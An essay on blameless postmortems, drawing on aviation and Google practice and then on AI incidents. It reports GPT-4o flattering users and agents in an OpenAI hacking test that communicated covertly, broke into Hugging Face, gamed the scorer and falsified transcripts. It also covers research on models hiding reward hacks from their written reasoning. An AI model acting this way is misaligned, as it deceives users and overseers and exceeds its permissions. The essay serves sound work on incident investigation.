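Even if a postmortem leaves out every name, the whole team may still know who typed the command. People also judge a decision more harshly once they know it turned out badly. Cook considers this hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents. Dekker admits that investigators who intend to follow the new view often slip back into the old one. For example, they may write that a pilot "lost situation awareness", which sounds like an explanation but means only that the pilot failed to notice something.

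In Google's example, a vice president says that somebody must have known a change was a bad idea and asks why nobody listened to that person. Google suggests that an engineer respond by asking whether there were warning signs and why people might have dismissed them. The engineer's question is better, but correcting a vice president in a meeting takes courage.

The best reply to the objection is that blamelessness is a promise about consequences. A company can't stop people from privately blaming a colleague, but it can keep the postmortem out of decisions about that person's pay and job. If it breaks that promise once, engineers will probably remember for a long time.

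### Negligence and decisions at the top

Some people may deserve blame. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* addresses this with "forward-looking accountability", which focuses on what people will do to improve the future. This works for honest mistakes but doesn't help much with someone who keeps ignoring the rules.

In a comment below his essay, Allspaw quotes from a safety review of Air France. The review panel included Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two researchers whose work he draws on. Pilots and others repeatedly told the panel that line managers had no power to hold pilots accountable for improper actions. The panel also found that a small percentage of captains routinely ignored some rules. So even experts who reject the search for bad apples counted a lack of accountability among the airline's safety problems.

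Blamelessness could also protect executives. If one of them insisted on a release date that left no time for testing, the postmortem might record only that the team was under time pressure. Google's rule against indicting any individual or team doesn't require it to be that vague. Investigators can ask the executive the same questions they ask the engineer, and the postmortem can record that the executive set the date, what they knew about the risk, and why it seemed acceptable. But if the people writing the postmortem depend on that executive for promotion, they may prefer not to ask, so someone outside the executive's part of the company should lead the investigation.

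### Where aviation ends the protection

Aviation has defined the limits of protection in more detail than most software companies have. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, written for private pilots, says that the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed how little information different parts of the industry shared. In 1976, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with NASA to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can use it to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA normally removed names and other identifying details within 72 hours.

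A person who reports a violation of the flying rules can also avoid a penalty if the FAA pursues the case. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, by a law firm, and AOPA describe the conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of competence or qualification.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the past five years.
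- The person reported it within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver removes only the penalty, and the finding that the person broke a rule still stands. Confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached.

The reporting system is good evidence for the first step in Allspaw's argument. According to AOPA, pilots often file a report to get the waiver, so protection brings in information that the authorities might not otherwise have. Protection also skews the reports toward mistakes for which pilots fear a penalty, so the number of reports is not a reliable measure of the number of mistakes.

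The line between protected and unprotected conduct is difficult to draw. Rotor & Wing International warns that deciding whether a violation was inadvertent can be daunting. For example, a pilot who misheard an instruction may deliberately climb to the wrong altitude without meaning to break any rule. Europe has a similar problem with gross negligence. Article 16 of the European regulation, as reproduced in *European Union Regulations*, withdraws protection for wilful misconduct and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (Langejan, 2023), a student thesis, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where acceptable behavior ends.

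The American waiver does not cover accidents, so it would not have helped the ValuJet mechanics. Software teams hold most of their postmortems after something has gone wrong for users, so an engineer at a company with blameless postmortems has a broader promise of protection than a pilot does. But the promise is weaker in another way, because the employer who makes it also decides on the engineer's career. A software company could copy the aviation system by writing down the exceptions before an incident and by letting people give their first account to somebody who has no influence over their pay or promotion.

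### Action items that nobody finishes

Even an honest postmortem prevents nothing if nobody carries out its action items. Google says that people often forget action items that aren't formally tracked, and that more outages follow. It therefore files each one in the same system as its other bugs and monitors which are still open. It also warns managers not to reward engineers for writing postmortems without rewarding them for finishing the action items.

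Twice a year, Google holds a week in which the engineers who close the most action items win small prizes. This must help clear the backlog, but counting closed items favors the easy ones. Adding an alert might take an afternoon, while changing the erasing software so that no operation can affect every server could take months. Managers should also look at which important items are still open.

### Evidence that postmortems reduce incidents

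Google says "with confidence" that its investment in postmortems has led to fewer outages and a better experience for users, but it gives no figures or comparison. Google has also improved its testing, monitoring and release methods, so even a large fall in outages would not show how much postmortems had contributed.

The erased servers provide more specific evidence. Google reports that in a similar incident three years later, a number of servers of the same type stopped taking traffic, and that the action items from the first postmortem greatly reduced the damage. This is believable, because limiting how many machines one operation can affect should reduce the damage. But this is a single case without numbers, which Google chose to illustrate its own method, and the postmortem did not prevent a second incident.

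Reporting is easier to measure than safety. After five years of the European regulation, the European Commission found that people were submitting more aviation incident reports, and that the reports were more complete and of better quality. It also found difficulties in applying the rules on just culture. The increase in reports is some evidence that people say more when they are protected, but the regulation also made some reporting mandatory, which would have increased the numbers anyway. The findings on reporting don't show that accidents fell as a result.

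Better reporting can make a successful program look like a failure. Suppose the true number of incidents at a company falls from 100 a year to 80, while the share that people report rises from 50% to 75%. Recorded incidents then rise from 50 to 60.

Counting only major outages, which nobody can hide, avoids this problem but leaves few incidents to compare. If a company has ten major outages one year and seven the next, the standard deviation of the difference is about √17, or 4.1, so a drop of three could easily be chance.

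A large company could get better evidence by introducing postmortems in some teams a year before the others and comparing how often incidents in each group repeated an earlier cause. The same reviewers would have to classify both groups' incidents from logs and user complaints, because the teams without postmortems would have fewer written records.

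## Postmortems when a model took part in the incident

When a model misbehaves, the people who trained it may be as surprised as its users, which makes a postmortem harder to write. OpenAI nevertheless published a detailed one about the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained the incident twice. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave one main cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". (Sycophancy is a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.) The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was much fuller. Willison (2025), in a note with the same title, found the first statement thin but compared the second to a good outage postmortem. OpenAI didn't use a standard template, but most of what it wrote fits into one.

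| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the behavior is unacceptable, and late that night it changes the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes the longer account |

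OpenAI says the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects reports from users, including one about ChatGPT's praise for a business idea. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives an estimate of how many of them the update affected or how often the model flattered them. Google's example postmortem gives figures for the damage, and OpenAI could have produced some for this incident. Grading about 430 answers from each version would usually have been enough to detect a rise in flattering answers from 5% to 10%.

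### Why the update flattered people

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This could happen even if each change looked harmless on its own. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below an honest one, user approval scores it 3 points above, and approval has 20% of the weight. The flattering answer then loses by 1 point (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). Now suppose two changes each add 15 percentage points to the weight of approval.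 The flattering answer still loses by 0.25 points with either change alone, but it wins by 0.5 points with both, so training starts to encourage flattery.

One weakness of user ratings as a reward is that the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt. The researcher John Schulman, quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), thinks this probably leads to sycophancy. The woman with the restaurant might well have given a thumbs-up to the model that told her to trust her instincts, but a stranger who knew about the loan probably wouldn't have.

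Lambert also suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. That guess is reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't confirm it. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the update without the new signal to isolate its effect. The evidence on memory is even weaker, since OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

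### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. However, the tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on such ratings, so a good result was to be expected.

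Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Lambert thinks this is typical of AI researchers, whose main skill is improving measurable scores.

The missing sycophancy evaluation was only part of the problem. OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Even if a sycophancy evaluation had produced a bad score, the same people could have decided that the same A/B results outweighed it. A rule against launching until someone had explained the testers' unease might have stopped the update without any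 new evaluation. Neither a sycophancy evaluation nor this rule would have corrected the reward signal.

OpenAI's account is blameless in the ordinary sense. It uses "we" throughout, names nobody, and explains why the launch seemed justified at the time. It leaves out how strong the A/B results were, how many testers had doubts, and who made the decision, so readers can't judge how close it was.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

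OpenAI's commitments of May 2 fall into three groups:

- New tests: OpenAI would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, measure how well models follow the Model Spec, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.
- Authority over launches: it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.
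- Communication: it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

None of these has a named owner, a deadline or a result that outsiders could check, and none addresses the reward signal. Only the first statement had dealt with training, promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also promised a choice of default personalities. ChatGPT later offered one called Nerdy, and OpenAI blamed that personality's reward signal for the goblins, so the response to the sycophancy incident may have contributed to the goblin one.

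The new tests are the easiest commitment to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a sycophancy evaluation. Wizwand's benchmark listing, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, gives scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. This is a large improvement, but the GPT-4o tested was a later version than the one OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, which addresses the cause directly but makes a low score on a similar evaluation less convincing.

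In May, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process, but by October it had a set of tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic conversations, and that OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Without a stable measure, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement lasted.

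OpenAI has kept its promise about communication at least sometimes, as when it published the drawbacks of the GPT-6 Luna update in October 2026. The commitment to give tests the authority to block a launch matters most and is the hardest to verify, because published scores show only that a test exists. To show that a bad score would stop a launch, OpenAI would have to announce a limit beforehand or describe a launch it had delayed for exceeding one.

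### Blame when a model is involved

Postmortems should still protect the people who worked with the model from blame. They know what a reward was supposed to encourage, which odd result they dismissed, and who was in a hurry, and they are more likely to say so if they won't be punished for it. A promise not to punish the model serves no purpose, since it has no job to lose.

Leaving out names is only part of a blameless postmortem, as another OpenAI incident shows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on June 27, two weeks earlier. Responders traced it to agents that were communicating in an unapproved way during a test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, a second alert led to the discovery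 of a serious breach, but the leaders of the response did not know about the agents' communication or did not see its significance.

The report names nobody, but it doesn't explain why the advice made sense to the people who gave it. Perhaps they thought odd behavior was normal in a hacking test. Nor does it explain why information that some employees had in June didn't reach the leaders in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warnings, and without an explanation most readers will probably think the same. OpenAI says it is still reviewing this part of its process.

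Investigators may also stop too early, once it is clear that the model did it. "The model decided to flatter users" explains no more than "the pilot lost situation awareness". A developer chose the training data, the rewards, the tests and the model's permissions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed the dangerous actions, but it also lists conditions that people had set up or allowed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI had also left its usual safeguards off and wasn't running its monitors of the models' written reasoning.

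Experimental evidence supports one of these conditions. When OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. People can change the prompt and software, but the training remains a problem because a model that behaves well only with the right prompt is still risky.

### When the culprit is an employee

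Blaming one employee can also end an investigation early. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The company promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

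Calling the change "unauthorized" means that it broke a rule, but doesn't explain why the software accepted it. An investigator would want to know who could edit the live prompt, and whether the software required a second person's approval or the company merely expected people to ask for it. The investigator would also ask why the change could reach so many users at once and why no automatic check stopped it. Even a crude check might have worked. If only 5% of replies to unrelated questions had mentioned South Africa, a test with 100 such questions would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing the problem.

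xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025, its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without approval, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. He remarked that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. Three months later, one person could apparently still change the prompt. A deliberate violation may deserve discipline, and a just culture allows for that, but discipline doesn't remove anyone else's ability to do the same thing. A required second approval does, and an ordinary software test can check it by trying to change the prompt from a single account.

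### A model's own account as evidence

When investigators ask a model why it acted as it did during an incident, it generates a new explanation, which may be a guess that fits the conversation. The model can usually read the conversation, but it has no reliable record of the calculations that produced its earlier words.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. A 2025 Anthropic study of the model's internal workings found that it had instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

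Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, but it can omit what influenced the action most. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, examined cases in which a hint added to a multiple-choice question had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where they could get a high score by choosing a wrong answer. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

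These tasks were easy, and the models could use a hint without writing anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found later in 2025 that written reasoning was much more informative when a task was too complex to do without it. The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the result may not hold for a new kind of incident. Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding bad behavior, but the lack of a stated motive is only weak evidence that the model didn't have one.

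Investigators may also need models to read the evidence. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive, and a second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

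Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the model lied to them, but they say they might have missed one. They also estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. To check how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each, a check that doesn't depend on anything a model says about itself.

A developer can treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Suppose the explanation is that the model praised a woman's restaurant plan because she sounded nervous. The developer can remove the nervous phrases from her message, keep the facts, and run both versions. If the failure rate was 20% and nervousness accounted for half of it, about 200 runs of each version would probably show the difference. If the rate stays at 20%, the explanation was probably wrong.

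### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI and outside investigators each published a report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26, 2026. The outside investigators included Wijk and Cotra from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which are both AI safety organizations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report has 37 pages and the outside report has 91.

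| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | What happened, why the safeguards failed, and what OpenAI will change | Which models took part and with what instructions, whether the test itself contributed, what happened in what order, and how the agents cooperated, reasoned and hid their actions |
| Period | May to July | June 26 to July 13, mostly from July 7 |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, training records and staff; the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers checked key findings | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
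| Explanation | Behavior that training had reinforced, apparently impossible tasks, missing safeguards and missed warnings | Impossible tasks that led agents to look for ways to deceive the automatic scorer |
| Outside its scope | Lessons about the response to early warnings, which OpenAI is still reviewing | OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the later breach of its systems |

The reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempt to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. The accounts overlap, because OpenAI also found that beliefs about the scorer led many agents to continue. The difference still affects the choice of fix, because hiding the solutions more carefully would help against the first motive but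 much less against the second. Removing impossible tasks should help with both.

Outside investigators got better evidence by pointing out to OpenAI that its data were incomplete. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that will find too few of the agents that declined to take part. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen by whether an agent had used the main communication channel.

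They had much less access to the causes in training. METR had published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data and find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. It recommended ablations for the most thorough investigations.

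The August investigation mainly covered the first half of that plan, which was the scope and character of the behavior. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage, and it redacted some information about how it had trained the model. The public has to rely on OpenAI for causes in training. OpenAI found that related misbehavior had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. This finding is a correlation, as it was with the goblins, and OpenAI reports no ablation.

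OpenAI also set the dates and could remove any information that wasn't already public. It did not pay for the work, but it provided about $400,000 worth of computing. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to soften their criticism. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was also posted, blamed OpenAI's terms and called for compulsory investigations of serious incidents.

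Broader access has not solved this. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees could use Anthropic's internal systems and publish findings on risks and incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not about an incident, followed three weeks later. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where they are relying on its judgment.

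### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now require AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

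Both laws set a high threshold. California's covers certain incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The European definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental rights. A general increase in flattery would probably not qualify under either law unless someone could connect it to a serious harm, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the one in GPT-4o.

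The reports also go to authorities, not to the public, and California exempts them from its public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as it does for pilots, but other developers can't learn from the reports unless the authorities publish the lessons.

A reporting deadline can also expire before investigators have enough evidence to establish a cause. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so a 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on August 4. By that date, the outside investigators had made only one visit and had not yet received the larger set of transcripts. An early report can describe what happened and what the company has done to contain it, but it should label any cause as provisional. OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o, for example, gave a single cause, and the company had to expand that explanation within days.

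The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to say less in postmortems. If someone harmed by a flattering chatbot sues, the sentence about testers who thought the model felt off helps show that the company was warned. American federal courts generally don't allow later repairs as proof of negligence, but that rule doesn't clearly protect a company's written analysis of its mistakes. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a postmortem that lists the repairs and leaves out who had doubts.

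American law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports on air accidents as evidence in suits for damages, but plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could protect an honest analysis of causes while leaving victims free to prove what happened from logs and testimony. It should apply only to reports by an independent body, because companies could otherwise put awkward facts into a postmortem to keep them out of court.

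Publishing a detailed postmortem has a mixed effect on a company's reputation. Willison was delighted by OpenAI's second account, and Lambert expected people to cite it as one of the best descriptions of how a company decides to release a model. But the account also gave critics their strongest evidence by disclosing that OpenAI had overruled its testers. A company that says little may avoid such criticism, at least until an employee or an outside investigator reveals what happened.

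### A template for behavioral incidents

A postmortem for a model's behavior needs five fields that software postmortems usually lack. OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-4o and the company's later documents only partly fill them.

| Field | What to record | GPT-4o in OpenAI's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | How often the behavior occurred before the change, during the incident and after the repair, with the prompts, settings, number of runs and grader's error rates | Not given |
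| Failure class | What counts as the same failure, what doesn't, and cases in which the opposite behavior is right | Flattery, validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions; no cases of warranted praise |
| Model lineage | The earlier version, the changes to data, rewards and prompts, and other models that share them or are already in training | An update to GPT-4o with new post-training; no list of other models that used the same signal |
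| Competing causal explanations | Each plausible cause, the evidence for and against it, and an experiment that could rule it out | User ratings, memory, fresher data and their combination; no ablation |
| Held-out results after the fix | Failure rates of the old and repaired versions on cases the engineers did not use, including contrast cases | None for the restored version; GPT-5 later scored better than a newer GPT-4o on OpenAI's own evaluation |

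The model's own explanation belongs under competing causal explanations, next to the experiment that would test it. Some fields will be empty when the first version is published, because an ablation may take weeks and a successor model may still be in training. Each empty field should have an owner and a due date, like any other action item.
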